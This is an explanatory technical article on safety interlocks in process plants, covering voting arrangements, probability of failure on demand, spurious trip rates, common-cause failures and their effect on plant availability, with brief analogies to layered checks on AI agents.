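# Spurious trips, alarm burden and operator bypass in safety interlocks that require every gate to pass

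## How a safety interlock works and the two ways it can fail

A safety interlock lets a process start or keep running only while certain conditions hold. A simple one keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. Refineries, chemical plants, offshore platforms and railways depend on much larger ones. Many of these are conjunctive, meaning that every condition must hold for the process to run. Each check is a gate, and any gate can stop the process by itself. An extra gate can catch a danger that the others would miss, but it can also stop the plant when nothing is wrong, and after enough false stops people find reasons to switch it off. Developers now build similar layers of checks for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software.

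Process engineers call the equipment that does this work a safety instrumented system (SIS). It consists of the sensors, logic and valves or switches that bring a process to a safe state, and it is separate from the controls that run the plant day to day. One SIS usually performs several protective tasks, each called a safety instrumented function (SIF). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets the design rules in two standards, IEC 61508 for all industries and IEC 61511 for process plants.

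### The conditions for running a fired heater

A fired heater is a furnace in which burners heat oil or another fluid as it flows through tubes. In AFPM's *Question 33*, a panel discussion among refinery engineers, Jeremy Theiss of Marathon Petroleum said the company's heater interlocks guard against two accidents, an explosion of unburned fuel in the firebox and a burst tube that feeds a fire. All of Marathon's heaters shut down on low or high fuel gas pressure, or on loss of process flow. Depending on how they draw their air, they may also shut down on loss of flame, loss of air flow or high furnace pressure.

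Three of these conditions illustrate the principle. If fuel pressure falls too low, the flame can go out while gas keeps entering a hot firebox. If the process flow stops, nothing carries the heat away and the tubes overheat. A flame detector catches flame loss from other causes. When any of the three conditions fails, the SIS automatically closes the fuel valves, which is called a trip.

Other conditions apply only before the burners light. The *Fired Heater Safeguarding Survey* (2014), a checklist from the safety consultancy Kenexis, lists these start permissives under a separate heading, including a flow of purge gas to clear the firebox, proof that the individual burner valves are closed, and a proven pilot flame. Unlike a trip, which shuts down a running heater, a missing permissive prevents the heater from starting.

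The running conditions must also allow for start-up, because a heater that needed a flame before admitting fuel could never be lit. Marathon therefore arms its flame trip in stages. After the first burner lights, the heater trips only if every flame goes out. Once more than half of the burners are lit, it typically trips when fewer than half show a flame. Theiss explained that the trip is staged because unnecessary trips during start-up and shutdown can themselves lead to unsafe conditions.

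### One safety function from sensor to valve

In their lecture slides *Introduction* (Norwegian University of Science and Technology, 2018), Lundteigen and Rausand divide a safety function into a sensor, a logic solver and a final element. In the heater's low-pressure function, the sensor is a transmitter on the fuel line that converts pressure into an electrical current, commonly between 4 and 20 milliamperes. The logic solver, usually a programmable controller, compares the reading with a preset limit. If the reading stays below the limit for longer than a short delay, the controller cuts power to a small solenoid valve, which releases the air or hydraulic pressure that holds the main fuel valve open. A spring then closes the fuel valve. IEC 61511 requires the system to stay in that state until someone resets it, unless the plant's specification directs otherwise.

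The trip delay filters out electrical noise. A longer delay reduces false trips but also slows the response to a real upset. In the AFPM discussion, Eric Légaré of the Andeavor refinery in Martinez gave a range of one to four seconds for this trip. Richard Todd of Norton Engineering Consultants added that the delay must not exceed the process safety time, the time an upset takes to become unsafe.

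A demand is an event that requires the function to act. In the textbook chapter *Safety Instrumented Systems*, Lundteigen (2026) counts process shutdown functions among those that face, on average, no more than one demand a year. The safe state is the condition that the function must bring about. For the heater, this means that the fuel is off and the fire is out. But an aircraft must keep flying until it reaches an airport, a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water moving, and some chemical plants must run until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could cause a runaway.

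The heater's interlock trips when power is removed, a design called de-energise-to-trip. A broken wire or a dead power supply therefore closes the fuel valve just as a real loss of pressure would. This is what people usually mean by "fail-safe", and Lundteigen acknowledges that it causes more unscheduled stops. The opposite design, energise-to-trip, needs power to act. Ed Marszal, in a Kenexis podcast on functional safety, gives the valve that releases pressure from a hydrocracker as a typical example. A dead circuit in this design can leave the plant running without protection, so IEC 61511 requires monitoring of the circuit and a back-up power supply.

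No safety function works every time. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability that it fails to act when a demand comes, and the standards sort functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by this number. SIL 1 covers a PFD from 0.01 up to 0.1. Each higher level is ten times stricter, and SIL 4 ends at 0.00001. According to Lundteigen, process plants mostly need SIL 1 and 2, and more rarely SIL 3. The arithmetic behind the levels is a multiplication:

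frequency of the hazardous event = demand rate × PFD

If fuel pressure collapses once in ten years and the function has a PFD of 0.01, the function fails to respond to a collapse about once in a thousand years. This calculation does not include false trips, so a function could shut the heater down every week for no reason and still have the PFD of a SIL 3 function.

Plants also spread protection over several layers. For a vessel under rising pressure, Lundteigen lists, in order, the design of the equipment, the ordinary control system, an operator who answers an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a mechanical relief valve. If gas escapes anyway, gas detection, emergency shutdown and evacuation follow. The layers add protection only to the extent that they are independent, which for two safety systems means separate sensors, logic and final elements. In practice, layers are often only partly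 independent. For example, an operator who answers an alarm usually works through the control system, which may be what has just failed.

### All must pass, any may trip

An operator would say that the heater runs only if all three conditions hold, and a safety engineer would express the same rule by saying that it trips if any one of them fails. The table lists every combination.

| Fuel pressure in range | Process flow present | Flame present | Do all pass? (run) | Does any object? (trip) |
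|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | no | no | yes |

The heater runs in one of the eight rows. The last two columns are opposites in every row, so the two wordings state the same rule. By De Morgan's law, "not (A and B and C)" is the same as "not A, or not B, or not C".

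Engineers abbreviate such rules as MooN, "M out of N", where M is the number of votes the function needs before it acts. Lundteigen counts votes to trip, which makes the heater 1oo3. Counting votes to run would make the same heater 3oo3, and the two conventions are easy to confuse.

The label 1oo3 can also describe three transmitters that all measure the same pressure. In that case, a designer can require two votes for a trip instead of one, accepting some missed dangers in return for fewer false trips. This doesn't work across the heater's three conditions. Loss of flow can burst a tube while fuel pressure and flame are normal, so a rule that required a second abnormal condition would trip the heater too late. When each gate guards against a different hazard, it is hard to avoid letting any one of them cause a trip.

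Pipework can impose the same rule without any logic. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) considers two shutdown valves in series in a pipeline. Closing either valve stops the flow in an emergency, but if either closes by mistake, it interrupts normal operation. Adding the second valve therefore makes the emergency stop more reliable but also makes an unwanted stop more likely.

### Failing to act and acting without cause

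A safety function can therefore fail in two ways, by doing nothing when a demand comes or by acting when there is none.

The first failure, not tripping when needed, is mostly hidden. A fuel valve that has seized open looks the same as a healthy open valve, and the fault may be found only in a test or an emergency. The second failure, tripping when nothing is wrong, is usually obvious within seconds because the plant stops. A heater may have perhaps one real demand a year, or fewer, so its operators may see several false trips for every trip that protected them, which makes their experience a poor guide to the interlock's value.

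Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, trace the second failure to three main sources. A component can fail in a way that causes a trip. The system's self-tests can find a dangerous fault, and the system may be designed to shut down in response. Sensors can also register a false demand, either by mistaking something harmless for a hazard, such as sunlight for fire, or by correctly detecting something that is no emergency, such as the flame of a welding torch. Flame scanners on fired heaters are a chronic source of trouble. Rodriguez, Abdul Wahab Ali and colleagues, engineers at Saudi Aramco, blame dirty lenses, poor alignment and coke deposits that block the scanner's view.

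The everyday vocabulary for all this is loose: nuisance trip, false trip, spurious stop and more. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, brought order to it by separating three levels:

- A **spurious operation** is the activation of a single element of the SIS, such as one sensor or one valve, without a demand.
- A **spurious trip** is the activation of one or more elements in such a way that the SIS performs a whole safety function without a demand.
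- A **spurious shutdown** is a partial or full shutdown of the process without a demand.

Suppose the heater has three flow transmitters and trips when two of them report low flow. One transmitter fails and reads zero, which is a spurious operation, and the heater keeps running. If a second transmitter fails the same way before anyone repairs the first, the fuel valve closes, which is a spurious trip. The heater goes out, and the unit that depends on its heat also goes down, which is a spurious shutdown.

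A spurious trip at one level does not always cause one at the next. A fire pump that starts for no reason is a spurious trip, but it need not shut anything down. Production can also stop without any action by the SIS, because of a pump failure or an operator's mistake. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that handbooks disagree about which level the term "spurious trip" refers to. A technical report from the International Society of Automation uses it for an unintended shutdown of the process, while the Norwegian PDS method, a standard way of calculating SIS reliability, uses it for a single element as well as for a function. Two plants can report very different trip rates because they count at different levels.

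### Why a "safe" failure still needs a limit

Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a spurious trip results from a "safe failure", a failure that puts the equipment into its safe state or makes that more likely. The first edition of IEC 61511, whose text is identical with the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), gives "spurious trip failure" and "nuisance failure" as other names for a safe failure. "Safe" here means that the function has not lost its ability to protect, not that the event is harmless. Voting at the IEC (2026) on a third edition of IEC 61508 ended on 13 November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

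Sometimes the safe state is itself hazardous, as in Lundteigen and Rausand's example of an airbag that inflates while the car is moving normally. More often the harm comes afterwards. Ye lists lost production, extra chances for human error while staff investigate and restart the plant, and a loss of trust that may lead operators to bypass the function, temporarily or permanently. Bypassing undermines the classification of these failures as safe, because a series of them can end with no protection at all. Unlike IEC 61508, the oil and gas industry's reliability database, OREDA, has long counted spurious activations as critical failures because of their effect on production.

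IEC 61511 requires the specification for a safety instrumented function (SIF) to state the "maximum allowable spurious trip rate for each SIF" before anyone designs the function (clause 10.3.2, quoted in Ye). The spurious trip rate (STR) is the expected number of spurious trips per year. Ye quotes the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment, which the IEC (2026) still sells as current. The 2003 edition listed a similar item.

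The clause requires the plant's owner only to decide how many false trips are tolerable and to record the answer. It does not require the permitted rate to be low, and Marszal argues in the Kenexis podcast that a maximum of infinity can be sound engineering, presumably for functions whose false trips have minor consequences. Neither standard offers a formula for the rate, and Ye finds that engineers, focused on PFD calculations, often ignore the requirement.

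### Trips and alarms

A trip acts automatically, while an alarm alerts an operator who then has to act. Plants often set both on the same measurement, with the alarm at a limit labelled H, for "high", and the trip further out at HH, for "high high". The gap between the two limits gives the operator time to notice the alarm, work out the cause and correct it. The Kenexis checklist includes high stack temperature, high outlet temperature and low oxygen as alarms.

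In the AFPM discussion, Tariq Malik of CITGO asked what a four-second delay before a heater trip could achieve, since no operator can react that fast. Légaré agreed that the delay was probably there to allow for instrument blips, not to give operators time to act. A hazard that develops in seconds needs a trip, because an alarm helps only when an operator has minutes to respond.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text treats an alarm as part of the safety system if the plant relies on an operator to respond to it by closing a valve when diagnostics find a dangerous fault in the safety instrumented system (SIS). That alarm must be independent of the ordinary controls.

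## How voting trades missed dangers against false trips

When several sensors measure the same thing, the number of votes required for a trip sets the balance between missed dangers and false trips. Each separate path to a vote is called a channel, such as one transmitter and its wiring in the heater's low-pressure function. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) describes the same trade-off for two sensors that protect a device in a particle accelerator, and recommends a third sensor to ease it.

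To see how large these effects are, suppose that each channel has an average of 0.02 dangerous undetected failures a year, which are faults that would keep it from voting to trip and that its self-tests do not find. Each channel also has an average of 0.05 spurious failures a year, which make it vote to trip when nothing is wrong. Technicians carry out a proof test once a year to check that each channel works, and they repair any known fault within 72 hours. Five per cent of the failures of each kind have a cause that affects all the channels at once.

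These are round numbers, but the first is close to field experience. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives a dangerous undetected failure rate of 2.3 per million hours, or 0.020 a year, for shutdown valves on oil and gas installations. It gives a safe failure rate of 2.0 per million hours, or 0.018 a year, about a third of the figure assumed here.

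### Votes to act and votes to stay quiet

Two shutdown valves in one pipeline are one-out-of-two (1oo2) for stopping the flow, because closing either valve is enough, and two-out-of-two (2oo2) for avoiding a false trip, because both valves must stay open.

The same reasoning applies to any MooN group, which trips as soon as M of its N channels vote to trip. It avoids a spurious trip only if at most M − 1 channels vote falsely, so at least N − M + 1 must not. A group that is MooN for tripping is therefore (N−M+1)ooN for avoiding spurious trips. In Ye's example of five sensors voting 2oo5, at least four must be free of false readings.

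A MooN group can lose N − M channels to dangerous failures and still act, and can absorb M − 1 false votes without tripping. The two tolerances always add up to N − 1. With three channels, 1oo3 voting tolerates two dangerous failures but no false votes, 3oo3 tolerates two false votes but no dangerous failures, and 2oo3 tolerates one of each. *Automatic Generation of RAMS Analyses from Model-based Functional Descriptions* (2020) shows this symmetry for three infrared fire detectors voting 2oo3. In its fault trees, which trace a system failure back to combinations of component failures, a missed fire and a false alarm each require two faulty detectors.

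### The chance of missing a demand

The derivation of PFD in NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics* starts from the fact that a dangerous undetected failure stays hidden until the next proof test. Let λD be the rate of such failures in one channel and T the time between tests. Just after a test, the channel works. After a time t, the chance that it has failed is about λD × t, provided this number is small. The chance grows steadily to λD × T just before the next test, so its average is half of that:

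PFD of 1oo1 = λD × T / 2 = 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.010

A 1oo2 group misses a demand only if both channels have failed. The chance of this at time t is (λD × t)², which averages (λD × T)² / 3, or 0.00013, over the interval. Multiplying the two channels' separate averages, 0.010 × 0.010, gives 0.0001, which is too low because technicians tested both channels on the same day, so both are most likely to be faulty at the end of the year. Testing them six months apart would lower the 0.00013 average by 38 per cent.

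The other cases follow the same pattern:

- A 1oo3 group needs three failures, and its average is (λD × T)³ / 4, or 0.000002.
- A 2oo2 group needs both votes, so a failure in either channel disables it. Its PFD is λD × T, or 0.020, twice that of a single channel.
- A 2oo3 group fails when any two channels have failed. There are three possible pairs, so its PFD is three times that of 1oo2, which gives (λD × T)², or 0.0004.

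Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* that the standard gets the same results by multiplying how often a group fails by how long it then stays failed. In a 2oo3 group, a first channel fails at a rate of 3λD and stays faulty for T/2 on average. During that time, one of the other two fails at a rate of 2λD, and the group then stays disabled for T/3. The product is again (λD × T)². The standard's formulas also include repair time, which would raise the single channel's PFD from 0.0100 to 0.0102 in this example.

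### The rate of false trips

Ye treats all spurious failures as revealed, because diagnostics, a routine inspection or the trip itself usually exposes them soon. The calculation therefore uses the repair time R, here 72 hours or 0.0082 of a year, instead of the test interval.

A single channel trips the plant at its spurious failure rate, λS = 0.05 a year. In a 1ooN group, any channel can trip the plant alone, so the rates add up to 0.10 a year for two channels and 0.15 for three. The rates also add when the channels guard against different hazards, so each added gate raises the plant's total rate of spurious trips.

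A 2oo2 group trips falsely only if the second channel fails while the first is awaiting repair. The first failure occurs at a rate of 2λS, and the chance that the other channel fails within the repair time is λS × R. The false-trip rate is therefore 2 × λS² × R, which is 0.00004 a year, or one false trip in about 24,000 years. In a 2oo3 group, any of three channels can fail first and either of the other two second, so the rate is 6 × λS² × R, or 0.00012 a year.

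Nobody should expect to see such figures in a real plant, because they assume that the channels fail independently.

### Common causes

A technician may miscalibrate all three transmitters in the same way, or one cold night may freeze all three pressure lines. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The usual model uses a single number, the beta factor (β), for the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause. The model splits the channel's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ.

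A shared failure affects the group as though it were a single channel. It therefore adds β × λD × T / 2, or 0.0005, to the PFD of any group that could otherwise survive a dangerous failure. It also adds β × λS, or 0.0025 a year, to the STR of any group that could otherwise survive a false vote. With these additions, the formulas for the five arrangements are:

| Voting | PFD | STR |
|---|---|---|
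| 1oo1 | λD T / 2 | λS |
| 1oo2 | ((1−β) λD T)² / 3 + β λD T / 2 | 2 λS |
| 1oo3 | ((1−β) λD T)³ / 4 + β λD T / 2 | 3 λS |
| 2oo2 | λD T | 2 ((1−β) λS)² R + β λS |
| 2oo3 | ((1−β) λD T)² + β λD T / 2 | 6 ((1−β) λS)² R + β λS |

The example's figures give these results:

| Voting | PFD | STR per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 1oo2 | 0.0006 | 0.10 |
| 1oo3 | 0.0005 | 0.15 |
| 2oo2 | 0.020 | 0.0025 |
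| 2oo3 | 0.0009 | 0.0026 |

Adding a second channel, with either able to cause a trip alone, makes a missed demand 16 times less likely but doubles the false trips. Many plants would accept that exchange. A third channel that can also cause a trip alone increases false trips by half, but lowers the PFD only from 0.00062 to 0.00050, because shared failures account for 0.0005 and adding identical channels can't reduce them. If the channels failed independently, the third would make a missed demand more than 60 times less likely.

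Requiring both of two channels to object has the opposite effect. False trips fall to a twentieth of the single channel's rate, but missed demands double. A guardrail on an AI agent works this way when it blocks an action only after a second classifier confirms the first.

The 2oo3 group has about one-twelfth the PFD of a single channel and about one-nineteenth the STR. Its PFD is about 40 per cent higher than that of 1oo2, but it trips falsely only about one thirty-eighth as often. This is why 2oo3 is popular for sensors. According to *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* (2021), many plants moved from 1oo1 or 1oo2 to 2oo3 to reduce spurious trips. The improvement takes more money and work, because the three channels together produce 0.15 spurious failures a year and someone has to repair each one, even though hardly any stop the plant.

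### The general formulas

For any M and N, with C(N, K) as the number of ways to choose K channels out of N, the formulas are:

PFD = C(N, N−M+1) × ((1−β) λD T)^(N−M+1) / (N−M+2) + β λD T / 2

STR = M × C(N, M) × ((1−β) λS)^M × R^(M−1) + β λS

In the PFD formula, N − M + 1 dangerous failures are enough to disable the group. The factor C is the number of sets of channels that could fail this way, and the divisor comes from averaging over the test interval. In the STR formula, M false votes cause a trip, and any one of the M channels could be the last to fail.

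Ye sets β to zero in the PFD formula when M = N, and in the STR formula when M = 1, because the group then has no redundancy for a common cause to defeat. This is a slight simplification, because a shared failure of three channels voting 1oo3 causes one trip, but 3λS includes it three times. Keeping β gives (3 − 2β)λS, or 0.145 a year instead of 0.15. Lundteigen and Rausand call that result "slightly odd", since common causes then seem to reduce false trips, but it follows from the beta-factor model. Keeping β also gives 2oo2 a PFD of 0.0195, which still rounds to 0.020.

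Four channels voting 2oo4 come close to the lowest value in both columns, with a PFD of 0.0005 and an STR of 0.0027. Qi, Kan and colleagues (2020), in *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems*, also identified arrangements that keep both numbers low. They found that common causes contribute most of the STR in sensors and logic solvers. In the example, common causes account for about 96 per cent of the 2oo3 group's false trips.

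### How large is beta?

The value of β matters more than the choice of formula. For a long time the oil and gas industry took it largely from expert judgement and data from nuclear plants. To measure it, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. They proposed 15 per cent for process transmitters and 12 per cent for shutdown valves, compared with 6 and 5 per cent in the 2013 SINTEF handbook. The results differed widely between installations. For some types of equipment, certain sites had no common-cause failures while others had an excessive share.

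With a β of 15 per cent, the example's PFD becomes 0.0016 for 1oo2, 0.0015 for 1oo3 and 0.0018 for 2oo3. All three move from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 2 range, and the third channel of 1oo3 adds even less protection than before. The 2021 handbook, which draws on the same field study, gives 8 per cent for shutdown valves.

The study measured β only for dangerous undetected failures. Spurious failures need a separate value because their causes differ. Rausand and Lundteigen (2017), in *Solutions for problems*, give the example of a valve that sticks because of corrosion or debris but closes spuriously when hydraulic fluid leaks from its actuator. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the IEC 61508 checklist for estimating β may not suit spurious failures. The 5 per cent used here for false trips therefore has less evidence behind it than the figure for missed demands.

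The basic model also assumes that a common cause disables every channel. The PDS method allows for causes that affect only some channels by multiplying β by a correction factor for each arrangement. NTNU lists the factors as 1.0 for 1oo2, 0.5 for 1oo3 and 2.0 for 2oo3. The 0.5 factor lowers the 1oo3 group's PFD to about 0.00025, so the third channel cuts missed demands by about 60 per cent instead of 19. This weakens the case against a third channel, although it adds the same number of false trips as before.

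### False trips that voting leaves in place

Voting filters out disagreements between channels. It can do little about an event that all of them register in the same way, such as low sun that three fire detectors read as flame. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the contribution of false demands separately:

STR from false demands = rate of false demands × (1 − PFD)

A well-designed function has a PFD close to zero, so it responds to practically every false demand. If sunlight triggers all three detectors in a 2oo3 group once in ten years, it adds 0.1 false trips a year to the 0.0026 caused by the group's own failures. More reliable detectors would not prevent these trips, because a detector in perfect order responds to the same sunlight. Voting could help again if the detectors worked on different principles, since sunlight might not trigger them all.

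Raising the trip threshold is another way to reduce unnecessary trips. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* recommends variable thresholds that operators can raise once they have gained experience with the machine. It also calls for a system to manage and safeguard these settings, because a wrong value can lead to damaged equipment.

Plants can also create shared causes of failure. To steady their process control, many fitted three sensors and controlled on the middle reading. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* notes that some then used the same three sensors for the 2oo3 trip, "without really analyzing it". If two of those sensors read low together, the controller may drive the pressure up without setting off the trip, so the same fault would both create the need for a trip and prevent it.

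Some false trips are deliberate, because the designer has set the system to trip when its self-tests find faults. N − M + 1 such faults disable a MooN group, and Rausand and Lundteigen consider it reasonable to shut down at that point, since running without protection may be too risky. This choice can cancel the benefit of 2oo2 voting. Suppose each channel in the example also had 0.04 detected dangerous failures a year. A single one disables a 2oo2 group, so the group would trip an additional 0.08 times a year, about thirty times its original rate. The 2oo3 group would trip only about 0.002 more times a year, because it takes two such failures to disable it.

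A safety function's STR is the sum of the rates for its sensors, logic and final elements, and voting among the sensors changes only the first of these. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate about 0.23 false trips a year for a pressure protection system with four transmitters voting 2oo4, one logic solver and two valves voting 1oo2. The valves cause 76 per cent of these trips. The logic solver causes 23 per cent, nearly all through detected faults that trip the plant. The transmitters cause only about 1 per cent, so a more elaborate vote among them would barely reduce the total.

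Changing how the valves vote is a difficult way to reduce spurious trips. 2oo2 voting would probably fail the SIL requirement, and Rausand and Lundteigen rule out 2oo3 and 2oo4 for valves because of cost, maintenance, complexity and sometimes weight. They suggest choosing valves with low rates of both dangerous and spurious failures and inspecting them for early signs of wear. More frequent proof tests would not lower the spurious trip rate (STR), because the test interval does not appear in its formula.

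### Where the published formulas disagree

Several sets of STR formulas are in use, and they don't quite match. Lundteigen and Rausand compare those in Rausand's textbook with the PDS method and with a technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA). For the example's channels, without any detected dangerous failures, the three sets give these false trips per year:

| Voting | Textbook | PDS | ISA |
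|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1oo2 | 0.0975 | 0.10 | 0.1025 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| 2oo4 | 0.0025 | 0.0070 | 0.0025 |

The 1oo2 results differ because the textbook counts a shared failure once, PDS counts it twice and ISA adds it on top of the two full rates. The larger gaps for 2oo3 and 2oo4 come from the PDS correction factors. These differences would matter little to a plant manager, since even the highest 2oo4 figure means one false trip in about 140 years.

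The treatment of detected faults makes a bigger practical difference. ISA's formulas count every detected dangerous failure as a potential false trip, while the PDS formulas leave them out. The textbook counts them, but assumes they trip a 1oo2 group only when both channels have a detected fault. With 0.04 detected failures a year in each channel, the ISA formula gives 0.18 false trips a year for 1oo2, and the other two give about 0.10. Each result is right for a plant whose logic solver responds to detected faults as the formula assumes. An engineer who picks a formula without checking that response can be wrong by almost a factor of two.

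Ye found a mistake in ISA's formula for 2oo4, which the oil company Saudi Aramco adopted in its own procedures. The formula doesn't convert 2oo4 into 3oo4 before calculating the STR, so the independent part becomes 12 × λ³ × R² instead of 12 × λ² × R. In the example, this makes the independent part about 2,500 times too small. The total falls only from 0.0027 to 0.0025, because most of it comes from the common-cause term. An engineer who left out common causes would wrongly expect one false trip in ten million years.

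*Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) reports further weaknesses in the existing formulas and proposes replacements, as Qi and colleagues did four years later. These refinements matter less than the inputs. Raising β from 5 to 15 per cent nearly triples the STR of a 2oo3 group, and one overlooked source of false demands can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

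### When one channel is out of service

All these results are for groups in which every channel works. When one channel of a 2oo3 group fails, the type of failure determines whether a trip needs a vote from one or both of the remaining channels. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a textbook extract, explains this for three controllers whose outputs keep a circuit energised. If one controller fails open-circuit, it permanently votes to trip, so a vote from either of the others is enough and the group becomes 1oo2. If it fails short-circuit, it can never vote to trip, so both of the others must, and the group becomes 2oo2.

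The same choice arises when a technician removes a transmitter for calibration, because the logic has to count the missing channel either as a vote to trip or as no vote. In the example, counting it as a vote to trip raises the STR to 0.10 a year during the work. Over 72 hours, that amounts to less than one chance in a thousand of a false trip, so the safer option has little drawback for a short repair. Counting it as no vote avoids this risk but raises the PFD of the remaining pair to about 0.020, more than 20 times the normal figure. If the plant ran like this for a month, its average PFD for the year would nearly triple.

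The low STR of 2oo3 also depends on someone noticing the first false vote. If a channel stuck at "trip" went unnoticed until the yearly test, it would wait an average of half a year for repair, and the group's STR would rise from 0.0026 to about 0.009.

Some systems remove a faulty channel automatically. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026) describes a railway interlocking in which three computers periodically compare results and switch off any that disagrees. In the triple computers that *A new modeling approach to the safety evaluation* (2013) analyses, the two remaining units continue as "2oo2". Here the label means that both units must produce the same wrong output before anything hazardous happens, so either one can prevent it. Counted as votes to trip, the pair is 1oo2, the safer of the two degraded states.

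Removing a channel works only if the others can keep operating. In Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip*, the reliability engineer Nguyen Khac Sau describes a case where they could not. Three controllers, R, S and T, protected a gas turbine generator with 2oo3 voting. Over about ten minutes, R's processing fell behind and it lost synchronisation with the other two. The system classed this as an unrecoverable dangerous fault, and R disabled its outputs, which forced all the safety channels to their safe values. The log showed fire, gas and emergency-button signals all at once, though there was no emergency, and the turbine tripped.

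Sau calls this trip an intended protective action and "not a spurious malfunction", because the system followed the manufacturer's design. It was still a spurious trip under Lundteigen and Rausand's definitions, because there was no demand. The 2oo3 formula does not cover this trip, because it assumes two healthy channels can outvote a faulty one. Sau advises treating the early synchronisation alarms as warnings of a trip, and prompt action on them might have kept the turbine running.

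## What happens to availability when every gate must pass

One safety function that trips falsely every 20 years would trouble nobody. A refinery unit or chemical plant has dozens of functions, though. If each can stop production by itself, their spurious trip rates add up just as the rates of the channels in a 1ooN group do. Availability, the share of time in which the plant can run, depends on that total and on how long each restart takes:

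hours lost per year = sum of the functions' STRs × hours lost per trip

### Forty functions in one plant

Suppose a plant has 40 functions whose sensors fail at the rates used above, and it loses 24 hours of production with each trip. For the last column, suppose also that trips occur independently and at a steady rate.

| Sensor voting in each function | False trips per year | Hours lost per year | Chance of a year without a false trip |
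|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 2.0 | 48 | 14% |
| 1oo2 | 4.0 | 96 | 2% |
| 1oo3 | 6.0 | 144 | 0.2% |
| 2oo3 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 90% |

The plant loses two days a year with single sensors. Changing to 1oo2 raises the loss to four days, or 1.1 per cent of the year, and 2oo3 cuts it to two and a half hours.

These totals cover only the sensors. In the pressure protection system that Rausand and Lundteigen analysed, the two valves alone caused about 0.17 false trips a year. Forty functions with valves like these would add about seven trips a year, far more than better sensor voting could save. The SINTEF handbook's rate for shutdown valves is much lower, and 80 valves failing at that rate would add about 1.4 trips a year if every safe failure closed a valve. Many functions also share their valves. All three conditions of the fired heater close the same fuel valves, so a plant engineer should count those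 valves only once.

The sum is also valid only if every trip stops the whole plant for the same length of time. If restart times differ, each function's STR must be multiplied by its restart time before adding. A function that rarely trips can cause more downtime than one that trips often if it shuts down equipment that takes a week to heat up again. Halving the restart time reduces downtime as much as halving the number of trips.

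### Gates that decide afresh each time

A yearly rate suits gates that watch a running process. A start permissive decides once per attempt, so the natural measure is f, the chance that the gate refuses when nothing is wrong. If n gates decide independently, a harmless start gets past all of them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one false refusal is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 40 permissives each block 1 per cent of harmless starts, together they block about a third. Reducing that to 5 per cent would require each permissive to block only about one harmless start in 780. The formula also applies to one gate that is checked n times in a row. If several gates check every step of a job, n is the number of gates times the number of steps. When n × f is small, the result is close to n × f, so the rates of rare trips can be added.

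Gates are seldom fully independent. If one cause, such as a dip in the power supply, makes several gates refuse together, the formula overestimates the share of starts that fail. If all 40 permissives refused on the same occasions, only 1 per cent of starts would fail. If half of each gate's false refusals came from a single cause shared by all the gates, 19 per cent would fail. The average number of refusals per start is 0.4 in every case, but a shared cause concentrates them in fewer starts.

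The formula gives too low a figure when gates tend to refuse on different occasions. For example, a low limit and a high limit on the same measurement can never both refuse at once. But even if no two of the 40 gates ever refused together, the chance of a failed start would be n × f, or 40 per cent, not much above the formula's 33 per cent. A wrong value of f can cause a larger error. An engineer who measures f during steady conditions will underestimate refusals on a cold start, when flows and pressures are still settling.

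### What one more gate is worth

In terms of production alone, another gate pays for itself if the accidents it prevents would cost more than the false trips it adds:

accidents prevented per year × cost of an accident > false trips added per year × cost of a trip

Suppose that a demand comes once in ten years, that every missed demand causes an accident, and that each channel can cause a trip alone. Every channel then adds 0.05 false trips a year, or 1.2 hours of lost production. The benefit shrinks quickly:

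| Channel | Accidents it prevents per year | Production loss per accident at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.099 | 12 hours |
| Second | 0.00094 | 53 days |
| Third | 0.000012 | 11.5 years |

The table leaves out deaths, injuries and pollution, which are often the main reason for having the function. But even a manager who cares only about production must count accidents, because a wrecked plant produces nothing. Apollonio (2015), in *Machine protection availability*, makes this point about particle accelerators, whose protection systems must prevent downtime from damage and also avoid causing downtime themselves. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), an accelerator at the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, had its first beam in September 2008. According to Wagner (2010), in *LHC Machine Protection System*, a faulty electrical connection then shut it down for repairs until late 2009.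 A loss of more than a year would justify the second channel in the table but not the third.

Shared causes reduce the benefit further. Raising β from 5 to 15 per cent lengthens the third channel's break-even point from 11.5 years to about 14. The effect is modest because these channels are reliable and the second has already removed most of the risk that a third could remove. It is much larger for fallible gates with common blind spots. Suppose each gate misses 20 per cent of dangerous events and independently stops 2 per cent of harmless ones:

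| Gates | Dangers missed, gates independent | Dangers missed, half of each gate's misses common to all | Harmless events stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% | 7.8% |

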